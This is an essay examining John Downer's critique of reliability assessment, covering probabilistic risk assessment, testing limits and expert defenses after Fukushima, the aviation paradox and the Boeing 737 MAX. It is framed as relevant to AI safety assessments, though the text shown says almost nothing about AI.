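# John Downer on how experts disown disasters, and what it means for AI safety assessments

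## What a reliability assessment claims, and why Downer doubts it

A reliability assessment is an expert judgment, often expressed as a number, of how likely a technology is to fail dangerously. Governments ask for one before they let anyone run a nuclear reactor or carry passengers on a new type of airliner, because they cannot wait to learn the failure rate of such machines from experience. Developers of advanced AI models now do something comparable when they test a model before release to judge whether people can use it safely. All of these decisions depend on how much a test or calculation can establish in advance.

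John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, thinks that reliability assessment can establish much less about the most dangerous technologies than officials suppose. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) starts from the accident of March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Before then, a widely used figure for the chance of a severe accident was one per reactor in 100,000 years. Japan and Germany changed their nuclear policies afterwards, but most countries went on trusting the same kind of calculation, and within a year the US regulator had licensed two new reactors in Georgia. Downer asked how expert assurances could stay credible after a disaster they had ruled out. His answer is that officials and commentators used four recurring arguments to explain the accident in ways that let the experts "disown"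 it. That answer matters only if the assessments deserved doubt, and the case for doubting them begins with how engineers calculate the number.

### Two pumps in a basement

The standard method for reactors is probabilistic risk assessment. Meltdowns are too rare, and reactors too few and too varied, to measure the meltdown rate of a particular design, so analysts calculate it instead. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power. They then work out which safety systems would have to fail before the core overheated, often drawing the combinations as a branching diagram called a fault tree. They look up a failure rate for each pump, valve and generator, and combine the rates, mostly by multiplying, into the plant's probability of a meltdown.

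A hypothetical plant loses its normal cooling once every ten years. It has two backup pumps, and either one can keep the core cool. In tests, each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, so that one pump's failure doesn't make the other's more likely, the chance of losing both is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. With one loss of normal cooling every ten years, that gives one meltdown every ten million years.

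Now suppose that both pumps stand in the same basement, and that one emergency in 1,000 brings a flood that disables both. The chance of losing both rises to slightly more than one in 1,000, and the expected interval between meltdowns falls to about 10,000 years. A single pump would fail in about two emergencies in 1,000, so adding the second halves the risk instead of cutting it by the factor of 1,000 used in the original calculation. The testers didn't detect this problem because they ran the pumps in a dry basement.

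*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects real cases of the same mistake. In 1982 a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean lost all four engines to volcanic ash. The calculated probability of losing all four was so low that airlines taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because of a number too large for it to handle. Control passed to an identical computer, which shut down for the same reason. Engineers know the danger and often build backups to different designs. Experiments suggest that this helps, though less than full independence would. Engineers could also measure how often two backups fail together, but they would have to test the pair as a single system for long enough to observe extremely rare events. They multiply the separate failure probabilities to avoid such tests.

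### WASH-1400 and the turn to likelihood

Until the 1960s, official American studies of nuclear power mainly examined how bad an accident could be, and their findings threatened political support for the technology. By Downer's account, which follows the science-policy scholar Arie Rip, the Atomic Energy Commission then shifted attention to how likely an accident was, treating only "credible" accidents, not "hypothetical" ones, as deserving political concern. But according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, engineers had been looking for accident probabilities since early in the Cold War, for technical as well as political reasons, and had struggled for decades. One early attempt produced a figure of 10<sup>-16</sup>. According to *WASH-1400* (2016), a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in 1975, a reactor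 with that accident rate might run for 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, established the new approach. The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led the work. In its press release, the NRC praised the study as an "objective and meaningful estimate" of reactor risk and compared that risk favorably with other natural and man-made dangers.

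Downer appears to be wrong that WASH-1400 relied on a separate, earlier "Rasmussen report" from 1967. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U. S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1979) uses "Rasmussen Report" as a name for WASH-1400 itself. The apparent error does little harm to his argument, since the objections he quotes concern the same work and method.

Those objections came from inside the profession. Brookhaven National Laboratory, the preferred contractor for the study, rejected the approach and lost the job. It thought that predicting probabilities from so little data would be "charlatanism." A congressional review panel complained in 1977 that the uncertainty ranges greatly understated the real uncertainty. In 1978, the review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that the new safety studies didn't emphasize their uncertainties enough,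 and that people were misusing the studies to decide whether reactor risks were acceptable.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of WASH-1400, called the study's peer review inadequate and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. Instructions issued with the statement still allowed NRC staff to use quantitative risk assessment in licensing, provided they took account of the review group's findings. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. According to the American Nuclear Society history, the study's reputation recovered because it had pointed to key weaknesses behind the accident.

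This recovery counts in favor of probabilistic risk assessment, but it supports a more modest use than the press release suggested. Analysts can find some of a plant's weak spots without finding all of them, but every route to disaster they miss makes their estimate of the total risk too low. Downer objects to that total. He uses the historian Theodore Porter's phrase "ideal of mechanical objectivity" for the belief that formal rules and calculation can fully and objectively establish a technology's risk. Engineers often acknowledge the limits of these calculations among themselves, but politicians and the public get the number without the caveats. A summary of a 2010 meeting between NASA and the NRC includes the reminder that all models are wrong, then warns on the same page that too much detail may erode decision makers' confidence. In a 2004 guide, the NRC advised its staff to avoid phrases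 such as "I cannot guarantee."

### Three billion hours

Engineers can't easily replace modeling with tests of the whole system when the required failure rate is very low. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) standard for each safety-critical system on an airliner, which allows, on average, no more than one failure in a billion hours. Running one unit for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years.

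Even that would prove rather little. If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving T hours without a failure is e<sup>-λT</sup>. A system that fails exactly once per billion hours on average would pass a billion-hour test 37% of the time, and so would many that are slightly worse. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, testers need a run so long that a system at the limit would survive it only 5% of the time:

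e<sup>-λT</sup> = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Ladkin (2015) gives the same rule in general form in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. For λ = 10<sup>-9</sup>, T is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit. Running 10,000 units side by side would cut the time to 34 years, if none failed.

This part of the argument does not depend on sociology. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined a promising shortcut, in which programmers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement so far. Using data from six programs, they calculated that just finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. They did find an exception for a system that receives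 one input a month. If a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to it.

Engineers therefore test the parts and let a model supply the rest, which leads back to the two pumps.

### Chickens and geese

Assessments also face a problem that more testing time would not solve. A test is evidence about real use only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and nobody has a complete list of what matters. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. Ladkin describes a program whose developers had explicitly tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that it had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

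Downer's favorite illustration is the test of whether a jet engine can swallow a bird, which *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer 2009) describes as it then stood. Engineers bolt the engine to an outdoor stand, run it up to climbing power and fire a freshly killed four-pound bird into it from a cannon, or an eight-pound bird if the engine is very large. The engine may be ruined, but it must not catch fire, throw blade fragments through its casing or become impossible to shut down. The engineers then fire a volley of eight 1.5-pound birds and another of sixteen three-ounce birds, after which the engine must still deliver at least 75% of its power.

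The FAA worked hard to make the test realistic. It preferred fresh birds because frozen ones may hold ice or dry out as they thaw. But testers often used chickens, which are cheap but rarely struck by aircraft in flight, and a cormorant of the same weight is denser and can do more damage. The birds in each volley arrived one after another, unlike a flock. Sixteen small birds was also a low number, since one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. The test included no volley of large birds, although geese fly in flocks, and Canada geese brought down US Airways Flight 1549, which ditched in the Hudson River in January 2009. Flocks also undermine calculations that count on spare engines, because a plane that has hit one goose is likely to hit another.

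The FAA could answer any one of these complaints with a better test, but that test would have its own untested assumptions. Downer calls the general position finitism. It holds that no finite set of tests settles how a system will behave, because an unlimited number of factors might matter and testers can control only some of them. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, Downer (2019) adds that the reasoning is circular. Engineers use a test to check their theory of the machine, but to trust the result they rely on another theory, that the test was representative.

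The historian Edward Constant objected, in effect, that technology works whatever philosophers conclude about proof: "most of our stuff works most of the time." Downer accepts this for ordinary technology, but replies that extreme reliability is a claim about near-certainty, so doubts too small to matter elsewhere become decisive. Suppose engineers are 99.9% sure that their model of a system leaves out nothing important, and the remaining 0.1% is the chance of a hidden flaw that causes a failure every 10,000 hours. That doubt alone contributes an expected failure rate of one per ten million hours, a hundred times the FAA's limit. To justify a claim to meet the limit, the engineers would have to be far surer of their model than people usually are of anything complicated. Airliners do meet the standard, which Downer attributes to long experience with designs that change slowly.

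### Aloha 243 and the epistemic accident

On April 28, 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, was cruising at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when eighteen feet of its fuselage tore away. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was killed and 65 people were injured, but the pilots managed to land.

Downer (2010) explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that Boeing had planned for a torn fuselage. Its designers had divided the aluminum skin into ten-inch panels bordered by "tear straps," which would turn a spreading crack aside so that a small flap opened and let the air out gently. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew that tiny fatigue cracks formed around rivet holes, but they believed that no such crack could grow from invisible to 40 inches between two inspections. On this airplane, the bonding between the metal sheets had failed and salt water had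 crept in, and cracks formed at one rivet after another along a row. None of them had to grow very far before they all joined at once into a crack too long for the straps to stop. Neither the designers' experiments nor the safety tests had reproduced this combination of conditions.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a reasonable engineering belief that turns out to be false. (In later work he prefers the term "rational accident.") The label is open to dispute, because the US National Transportation Safety Board also faulted Aloha's maintenance program, and a reader who gives that finding more weight will see an ordinary lapse. The airline protested that it had complied with the rules, and Downer notes that few if any sanctions followed. The tear straps are better evidence for his view. They were a safeguard in case inspections missed something, and they failed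 because the designers had misunderstood how cracks could spread.

The idea extends the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some disasters are unavoidable in systems whose many parts interact in unexpected ways and too fast for people to step in. His main example was Three Mile Island, where a leaking filter, closed valves, a warning light hidden behind a tag and a stuck relief valve coincided. Each fault was trivial and that particular combination was very improbable, but a plant with billions of possible combinations will sooner or later produce one of them. Perrow thought that accidents with a single cause, like Aloha's, were avoidable in principle. Downer disagrees, because the false belief behind the Aloha accident looked exactly like a true one beforehand.

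The two kinds of accident also differ in how likely they are to recur and how much engineers can learn from them. The coincidence at Three Mile Island might never happen again, and engineers learned almost nothing new about valves from it. A false belief about metal fatigue, by contrast, endangers every similar aircraft until somebody discovers it and engineers can correct it. Epistemic accidents should also be more common in novel designs, because engineers have less experience on which to base their beliefs. Downer counts Fukushima as one, at least in part, because its builders based the flood defenses on the best seismology of their day. He concedes that seismology had arguably advanced by 2011, which weakens the claim.

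## Fukushima: four ways to disown an accident

When the earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. on March 11, 2011, three of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors were running. They shut down automatically, according to Inkstick's *Accidents, Paradoxes and the Epistemic Future of Nuclear Policy* (2021). But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor stops, so pumps must keep water flowing past it. The plant lost its outside power, and then the tsunami arrived. Charles Perrow, writing three weeks later in *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (2011), noted that the original engineers had expected waves of up to 10.5 feet and thought a 13-foot cliff was high enough. The wave was probably between 30 and 46 feet. The backup power failed too, and three reactors melted down. Operators borrowed flashlights from nearby homes to read their gauges, and their emergency plans did not mention cooling a reactor with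 seawater.

One flood had defeated several backups, as in the example of the two pumps in a basement. The physicist M. V. Ramana, in an essay reprinted in The Asia-Pacific Journal's *Nuclear Energy and Risk* (2012), pointed out that assessors of new reactors were making a similar mistake. For the EPR, a French design, they calculated that a total loss of outside power would lead to core damage once every 12 million years per reactor. They got such a low number by treating the other failures as essentially independent of the power loss.

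The figure that framed public discussion before 2011 was less extreme, at one severe accident per reactor every 100,000 years. As Downer explains before making his criticisms, Fukushima does not strictly refute that figure, although it appears to.

### Blaming the thermometer

An amateur who measures the boiling point of water and gets 98 degrees Celsius should suspect her thermometer before she suspects the textbooks. Downer uses this example to introduce an argument that philosophers associate with Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. A theory T predicts nothing without further assumptions A, for instance that the thermometer works and the water is pure. If T and A together predict an observation, and the observation doesn't occur, logic permits only this conclusion:

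not-T or not-A

Either the theory is wrong or one of the assumptions is, and the experiment alone can't show which. Scientists often keep a good theory and look for the faulty assumption, and they are often right to do so.

Nuclear experts could do the same after Fukushima to protect the claim that their methods produce trustworthy accident rates. Those who used the interpretive defense said their assessments hadn't ruled out anything that happened. Those who used the relevance defense blamed the assumption that this plant was typical of others, and those who used the compliance defense blamed the assumption that people would follow the rules. Only those who used the redemption defense conceded an error in the assessments themselves, which they promised to correct. Downer therefore can't dismiss the defenses just because they protect a theory, and has to show that each one is weak on its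 merits.

### "Beyond design basis"

A plant's design basis is the set of conditions, such as the highest flood, that its designers and assessors assume it must withstand. If the design basis specifies a ten-meter flood and the sea rises twenty meters, the assessors can reply that they made no promise about twenty-meter floods, so their calculations contained no error. This is the most common form of the interpretive defense. Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, told the press that the plants hit by the tsunami had "acted as they were meant to, including Fukushima." Many experts went further and called the accident a completely unpredictable "black swan," as the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (2011) notes in *Fukushima, Flawed Epistemology, and Black-Swan Events*.

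Downer grants that "failure" is a loose word. Engineers design reactors to survive broken valves and to contain accidents, so a contained accident can count as the system working. He also thinks the argument that the tsunami was beyond the design basis excuses many of the people who built the plant, since they could only build to the specification they received. But it doesn't excuse the assessment, because choosing the right flood height is part of assessing a plant, and a tsunami beyond the design basis means that the design basis was wrong.

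The coast's history strengthens his reply. Geologists knew of a similar tsunami in the year 869, and *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) cites evidence that such tsunamis recur there about every thousand years. A plant that melts down in every thousand-year flood can't have a meltdown rate of one in 100,000 years, however reliable its pumps are. Over a 40-year working life, it would have about a 4% chance of being hit by such a flood.

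One of Downer's quotations for this defense is misleading, though. He quotes the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, as saying that Fukushima itself could be considered a "success." In Perrow's fuller version, the society said this of "containing the radioactive materials." It made the remark on March 12, a day after the earthquake. By April 1 the containment at three reactors appeared to have failed, but a remark made so early is poor evidence of how experts defended their assessments once they knew what had happened. King's remark is better evidence because he made it at the end of March.

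### Twenty-three American plants

The relevance defense treats the failed assessment as unlike all the others. George Monbiot, a *Guardian* columnist, called Fukushima "a crappy old plant with inadequate safety features," and many commentators treated the accident as a product of Japanese regulation or culture. Downer accepts that assessment practices differ between countries and change over time, and that Japan has unusually many earthquakes.

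He replies that the reactors were American. General Electric designed them, and 23 US plants were using the same Mark 1 design. American authorities had therefore assessed and approved it repeatedly, as had regulators in Spain, Switzerland and elsewhere. Regulators had also reassessed these reactors after the 1960s, using updated methods, and declared them safe. Japan's regulator had extended Fukushima Daiichi's license by ten years only a month before the accident, according to Ramana in The Asia-Pacific Journal. The NRC had also just renewed the license of Vermont Yankee, a reactor of similar design, for another twenty years, as Downer and Ramana (2020) recount in *Empires built on sand*. In August 2011 an earthquake in Virginia exceeded the design basis of the North Anna plant, so underestimating earthquakes was not only a Japanese problem.

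The defense also has a poor record. American authorities presented the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as exceptional, and Soviet experts thought nothing like it could happen in their country. In 1983 B. A. Semenov, head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote that a serious loss-of-coolant accident was "practically impossible" in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. Three years later, a reactor there exploded. Western officials then called it a Soviet accident rather than a nuclear one. An Indian nuclear agency claimed on its website that living beside an "intelligently-designed" plant, meaning one of a different type from Chernobyl's, carried the same risk as driving 125 feet.

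Downer isn't quite right that Chernobyl disproved Semenov. The reactor's power surged out of control during a low-power test, which is a different kind of accident from the one Semenov had dismissed. But this distinction hardly helps the people who relied on him, since the disaster happened in a way his assurance didn't cover.

### If people had obeyed the rules

Every assessment depends on unstated conditions, such as "given proper maintenance." In the compliance defense, experts use these conditions to blame the people who broke the rules instead of the calculation. At Fukushima, they could point to many failings. The operator, TEPCO, had hidden regulatory breaches for years, including data about cracks in important pipes. Japan's nuclear regulator answered to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. James Acton and Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research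 institute, concluded in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* that the accident "does not reveal a previously unknown fatal flaw associated with nuclear power."

Downer takes this defense more seriously than the interpretive and relevance defenses. He accepts that there is compelling evidence of misconduct and that it contributed to the disaster, but he doesn't think an assessor may leave misconduct out. People sometimes break rules in every institution anyone has studied, so an assessment that assumes perfect obedience is wrong in the same way as one that underestimates earthquakes. When the claimed rate is one failure in 100,000 years, even rare misconduct can easily be the largest part of the risk.

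Perfect obedience may not even be possible, because no rulebook covers every situation. The sociologist Brian Wynne argued that the operators at Three Mile Island, whom investigators blamed, had responded rationally to ambiguous instructions and instruments. In his 2014 paper, Downer compares accidents to crimes. Nobody concludes that a society could abolish crime just because any particular crime was avoidable. Likewise, Acton and Hibbs may be entirely right about Fukushima without having shown that nuclear accidents in general are preventable.

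The defense would still have some merit if its users could measure how much less often people break rules at well-run plants. The risk at those plants would really be lower, and regulators elsewhere could reasonably claim some credit for that. But assessors would then have to include a rate of misconduct in their calculations, which is what Downer is asking for.

### Found and fixed

In the redemption defense, experts admit the mistake and promise to correct it. After a quick review in 2011, the NRC announced that its assessments "do not adequately weigh the risk" of threats to emergency generators, and began to revise them. The IAEA produced a five-point plan. Downer agrees that such lessons improve assessments, but he objects that nobody can tell by how much, since fixing one error doesn't reveal how many remain undiscovered. Some fixes were also slow or optional. When the NRC licensed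 two reactors in Georgia in 2012, it did not commit the builders to making the changes its own Fukushima review might require, and its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against approval for that reason.

The redemption defense has some statistical support. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), an analysis of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, accidents costing more than $20 million have become less frequent per reactor since the 1970s, so the industry does seem to have learned. But Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in that database, so the risk from rare, enormous accidents could still be large even though accidents have become less frequent. The same analysis gives a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years.

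Downer's objection also applies more strongly to some repairs than to others. A higher sea wall protects a plant only against the sea. After the safety reviews that followed Fukushima, British operators acquired mobile pumps and generators, which they could use after a flood, a fire or something nobody has thought of. This equipment reduces the damage from accidents the calculation missed, though it doesn't make the accident rate calculable.

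### Three accidents or one

If the official calculations were right, Downer writes, Japan must have been "incredibly unlucky." He doesn't work out how unlucky the industry as a whole would have been, so the following estimate is not his. The European Nuclear Society's *Operating experience with nuclear power plants* puts the world total at 15,080 reactor-years by the end of 2012, and a figure of 14,767 for March 2012 appears in Energy BC's *Nuclear power plants, world-wide*. With some 436 reactors in operation, the total in March 2011 was about 14,300. At one severe accident per 100,000 reactor-years, the expected number by then was

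λ = 14,300 / 100,000 = 0.143

If accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of exactly k of them is e<sup>-λ</sup>λ<sup>k</sup>/k!, where λ is the expected number. The probability of at least three, the number reached with Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, is about 1 in 2,300.

Suppose somebody sets aside Three Mile Island because the plant contained most of the radiation, and Chernobyl because the design was Soviet. Only Fukushima remains, and the probability of at least one accident is about 13%, which few people would consider low enough to reject a theory.

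The effect on a person's confidence is larger still. Suppose someone begins 99% sure that the rate is one in 100,000 and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is one in 10,000. (The NRC calculated roughly the higher rate for Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania reactor with the same type of containment as Fukushima's.) An accident is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so each accident she counts multiplies the odds in favor of that rate by ten. Time without accidents favors the lower rate, and over 14,300 reactor-years it multiplies those odds by 0.28.

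| Accidents counted | Chance of at least that many at 1 in 100,000 | Confidence left in 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 2,300 | 26% |
| Two | 1 in 110 | 78% |
| One | 13% | 97% |

The calculation is crude. It gives every reactor the same accident rate, compares only two possible rates and counts Fukushima's three meltdowns as one accident. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) puts the total at three to five core damage events, depending on how Fukushima is counted. The conclusion also depends on which official figure is being tested. At one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more is 17%, so the historical record is consistent with the NRC's figure for Peach Bottom. But it is strong evidence against an average of one in 100,000 for the reactors the world has actually run.

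Experts who exclude an accident seldom exclude the accident-free years of similar reactors. Anyone who drops Chernobyl should also drop the years of the reactors built like it, and anyone who drops Fukushima because of its age should drop the years of other old plants. That would remove a large part of the 14,300 reactor-years, and the remainder would be far too small to confirm a rate of one in 100,000. Downer objects that experts treat the reactors that fail as exceptional and the rest as normal.

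Downer agrees with the philosopher Karl Popper at least that evidence must at some point become too credible to ignore, even if not everyone agrees. He gives no rule for when to stop blaming the thermometer, which is a gap in his account. He relies instead on repetition. An amateur who changes her thermometer three times and still reads 98 degrees should start to question the textbook figure. She may discover that she lives 2,000 feet above sea level, where water boils at about 98 degrees, and that the simple rule she learned left out air pressure.

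### Dams, bridges and Germany

The most detailed reply to Downer comes from an engineer with a career in the British nuclear industry, who writes as William Collins. In *Is Nuclear Power Safe?* (2022), he agrees with Downer that nobody can calculate a probability as low as one in a million per reactor-year, because nobody can list every possible accident. He guesses that the limit lies around one in 10,000. He also agrees that the industry was wrong to suggest otherwise. But he thinks the calculations are still worth doing, because engineers use them to decide how many pumps and valves a plant needs. Such results can be useful even if the total probability is wrong, as with the weak spots that WASH-1400 identified before Three Mile Island.

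Collins mainly objects that Downer singles out nuclear power. Downer compares reactors to dams and bridges, whose failure he says the public regards as too unlikely to consider. Collins answers that the United States alone has recorded 1,645 dam failures since 1848. In 1975 the Banqiao dam in China and others nearby collapsed in a flood beyond their design basis, killing an estimated 230,000 people by his figures, and the Chinese later rebuilt Banqiao. Engineers investigate such disasters, improve their designs and carry on. Collins sees no reason to call this "disowning" for reactors if it counts as learning for dams.

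This is a fair criticism of both the comparison and Downer's labels. An honest investigator who finds that an operator broke the rules has to say so, and her report will look like the compliance defense. However, engineers can check their claims about American dams against the 1,645 recorded failures that Collins cites, while reactor assessors have had only a handful of severe accidents, in several different designs. Each accident they set aside removes a large share of their evidence.

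Downer quotes officials, an industry society and journalists, including a contributor to the magazine *New American*, but he doesn't systematically sample public statements or count them. His examples show that people made these arguments, but not that the arguments kept nuclear power going. Governments had other reasons to continue, including climate change and the money already spent. Downer notes that the number of reactors under construction, planned or proposed worldwide rose from 547 before the accident to 558 a year later, which he treats as a sign that the industry's credibility survived. But Germany closed eight of its seventeen plants within months and decided to close the rest, and public opposition in Japan was still strong in 2014. Germans could hear the same four defenses as everyone else. Downer acknowledges both countries as exceptions but doesn't explain why the defenses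 failed there.

### The empty town

A year after the accident, Tomioka, a town near the plant, had one resident left, a farmer who had stayed to feed the abandoned animals. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* adds a different kind of argument to the original four, which concedes that accidents may happen but holds that the harm is tolerable. King said that as far as anyone knew, nobody had died of radiation at Fukushima. Others compared the IAEA's estimate of about 4,000 eventual deaths from Chernobyl with the 24,000 lives that coal plants in the United States were said to shorten every year.

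Downer replies that nobody can know the death toll with such confidence. Researchers must choose a theory of how low doses affect the body and decide whose deaths to include, and their published estimates for Chernobyl run from 4,000 to 985,000. He is right about the uncertainty, but the two ends of that range aren't equally plausible. Collins cites a 2008 United Nations review that found no persuasive evidence of health effects from radiation in the general population apart from thyroid cancer. He adds that 4,000 extra deaths among the recovery workers would be too few to detect, because about 100,000 of them would die of cancer anyway.

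Downer's argument about money is stronger. By November 2013 the Japanese government had set aside over 8 trillion yen, about $80 billion, for the cleanup, not counting the cost of dismantling the reactors. American operators had to maintain a shared insurance pool of only about $12 billion, and the law protected them against claims beyond it. The accident could also have been much worse. Japanese leaders considered evacuating Tokyo, and according to Downer the main danger to the city came from a pool of used fuel above one of the damaged reactors. A wrong accident rate in an assessment can do damage long before the next accident if it leads a government to leave such costs out of its energy planning as too improbable.

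Downer also makes clear in the 2014 paper that none of this requires a conspiracy. He thinks nuclear engineers are mostly sincere, unlike the companies some sociologists study that spread doubt on purpose, as tobacco firms did about lung cancer. A specialist estimates a quantity and knows the estimate's weaknesses, but a colleague in another field uses the figure without those caveats. After several such steps, a minister receives a number that looks much firmer than it did to the people who produced it. Downer and Ramana likewise say they don't mean to call reactor experts corrupt or incompetent.

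Downer (2024) returns to the accident in the final chapter of *Rational Accidents*, "Fukushima Revisited: Reaping the Whirlwinds of Certainty." The chapter follows a long study of civil aviation, where engineers appear to have achieved the extreme reliability that he thinks tests and models can't establish. Downer argues that the practices that make jetliners safe are much harder to transfer to other technologies, including nuclear power, than people suppose.

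## Jetliners and driverless cars: where experience can check the assessment

Airlines fly thousands of copies of an approved jetliner design, often for more than 20 hours a day, and over the decades failures have been about as rare as the FAA predicted. Downer cites an estimate that someone who took a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash. Yet if tests and models can't establish extreme reliability, the FAA should be as wrong about airliners as nuclear regulators were about reactors. Its formal method is much the same as theirs, and its bird tests and engine calculations rest on equally doubtful assumptions. Downer calls this the aviation paradox and builds *Rational Accidents* around it.

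At a forum on nuclear energy and climate change, a manager in Chinese infrastructure argued that the engineering and management that made flying safe could also make reactors safe. If Downer's explanation of why airliners are safe is right, that conclusion doesn't follow.

### How airliners earned their numbers

Downer's explanation starts with how much jetliners fly. A flaw that causes one failure in ten million hours will probably escape any test program, but it will show up in a large fleet. Investigators then work hard to find the cause, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years. In the 1950s they traced the loss of De Havilland Comet airliners to rectangular windows, which concentrated stress at the corners until the metal cracked. Pressure tests had missed the problem because they didn't reproduce real flights closely enough. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

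Such lessons are often very specific. What engineers learn about cracks around one pattern of rivets may be useless for a fuselage built another way, so they benefit from it only if they keep the design. Downer calls it design stability when a technology changes slowly enough that experience with older versions remains evidence about new ones. Lightweight composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, which carry the pilot's commands electronically, could have saved manufacturers a lot of fuel, but they waited to adopt them until air forces had used both for decades.

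The FAA can therefore judge a new airliner largely by its predecessors. It looks at how they performed, checks that the changes won't make things worse, and assumes that the new airliner will do about as well. An army similarly estimates the reliability of its rifles by counting how often they have jammed. The FAA still needs tests and models, but only to cover the differences between one airliner and the next.

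Manufacturers also need a reason to accept the cost and delay. According to Downer, the market provides one, because an airplane with a reputation for crashing can be a commercial disaster.

Boeing's 787 Dreamliner exposes a weak spot in Downer's account. Slayton and Spinardi found that many aviation engineers considered the plane's move to composites radical. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative those engineers are. But if he counts every innovation that worked as modest, no safe airplane could ever be evidence against his theory. His better answer is that these materials had a long record of military service, which anyone could have verified before the plane carried passengers.

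Concorde, which really was new, is his main test case. Flying at twice the speed of other airliners required unusual wings, heat-resistant alloys and a higher cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights in 27 years and had one fatal crash, in Paris in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners and that regulators should have refused to approve it. One crash is weak evidence for that, because an airplane that crashed on average once in a million flights would still have about a 5% chance of crashing at least once in 50,000. Concorde was probably less safe than its rivals, but it flew too little for anyone to be sure.

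### Why reactors can't copy them

Reactors have the same shortage of experience. Confirming a rate of one accident per 100,000 reactor-years with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, but reactors had run for only about 14,300 by March 2011.

Nuclear reactors also vary much more than airliners do. Some use pressurized water, others boiling water or gas, and each type has gone through several generations. Even nominally identical plants differ, because builders adapt them to local flood and earthquake risks. Engineers can learn broad lessons from an accident, such as not putting every backup generator underground, but few of the detailed lessons that aviation has collected.

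Downer and Ramana follow the problem through the approval of the AP1000, the Westinghouse design that the NRC licensed for Georgia. Westinghouse calculated that the reactor's core would melt once in 2.4 million years and that the reactor would release a large amount of radiation once in 27 million. Much of its case depended on a new emergency cooling system that needs no outside power. Valves open and water from a tank in the roof pours over the steel vessel that encloses the reactor. As the water evaporates, warm air rises out of the top of the surrounding concrete building and draws cool air in through openings in its sides. The tank holds enough water for 72 hours.

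This would have helped at Fukushima, but the industry had decades of experience with powered cooling and much less with a system like this. Arnold Gundersen, a former nuclear executive, argued that its air openings would make a radioactive leak more likely and more harmful.

If reactor builders keep an old design, they therefore also keep its known weaknesses, but if they replace it, they lose some of the little experience they have. Downer and Ramana add that ignorance makes the reactor itself less safe, as well as the forecast less accurate. A meteorologist's mistake doesn't cause rain, but engineers can't design against a failure they haven't thought of. Aircraft engineers learned about such failures partly from crashes, but no government would knowingly accept a comparable series of meltdowns in order to learn from them.

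### The 737 MAX and the missing bolts

Aviation's advantage isn't permanent either. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX updated an old design with larger, more efficient engines. Because the 737 sits low, Boeing had to mount them further forward, which sometimes made the nose pitch up, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. Boeing added software called MCAS to correct this. The FAA's process was less demanding for existing technology, and the agency treated the MAX as largely the same as approved models. In both crashes, a faulty sensor gave a wrong reading of the airplane's angle, and the software activated repeatedly until the crew lost control, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2024).

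Boeing had kept the 737's design looking stable. The long record of earlier 737s was good evidence about the parts they shared with the MAX, but it provided no evidence about how MCAS would behave when a sensor failed.

The crashes also produced familiar excuses. MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) records that Sam Graves, a US congressman, said pilots trained in the United States would have coped. Others blamed Boeing's design process or the FAA, and a government inspector general found weaknesses in how the FAA certified aircraft and delegated work. The second crash came less than five months after the first, which made it harder to treat the first as a local failure, and regulators then grounded the fleet.

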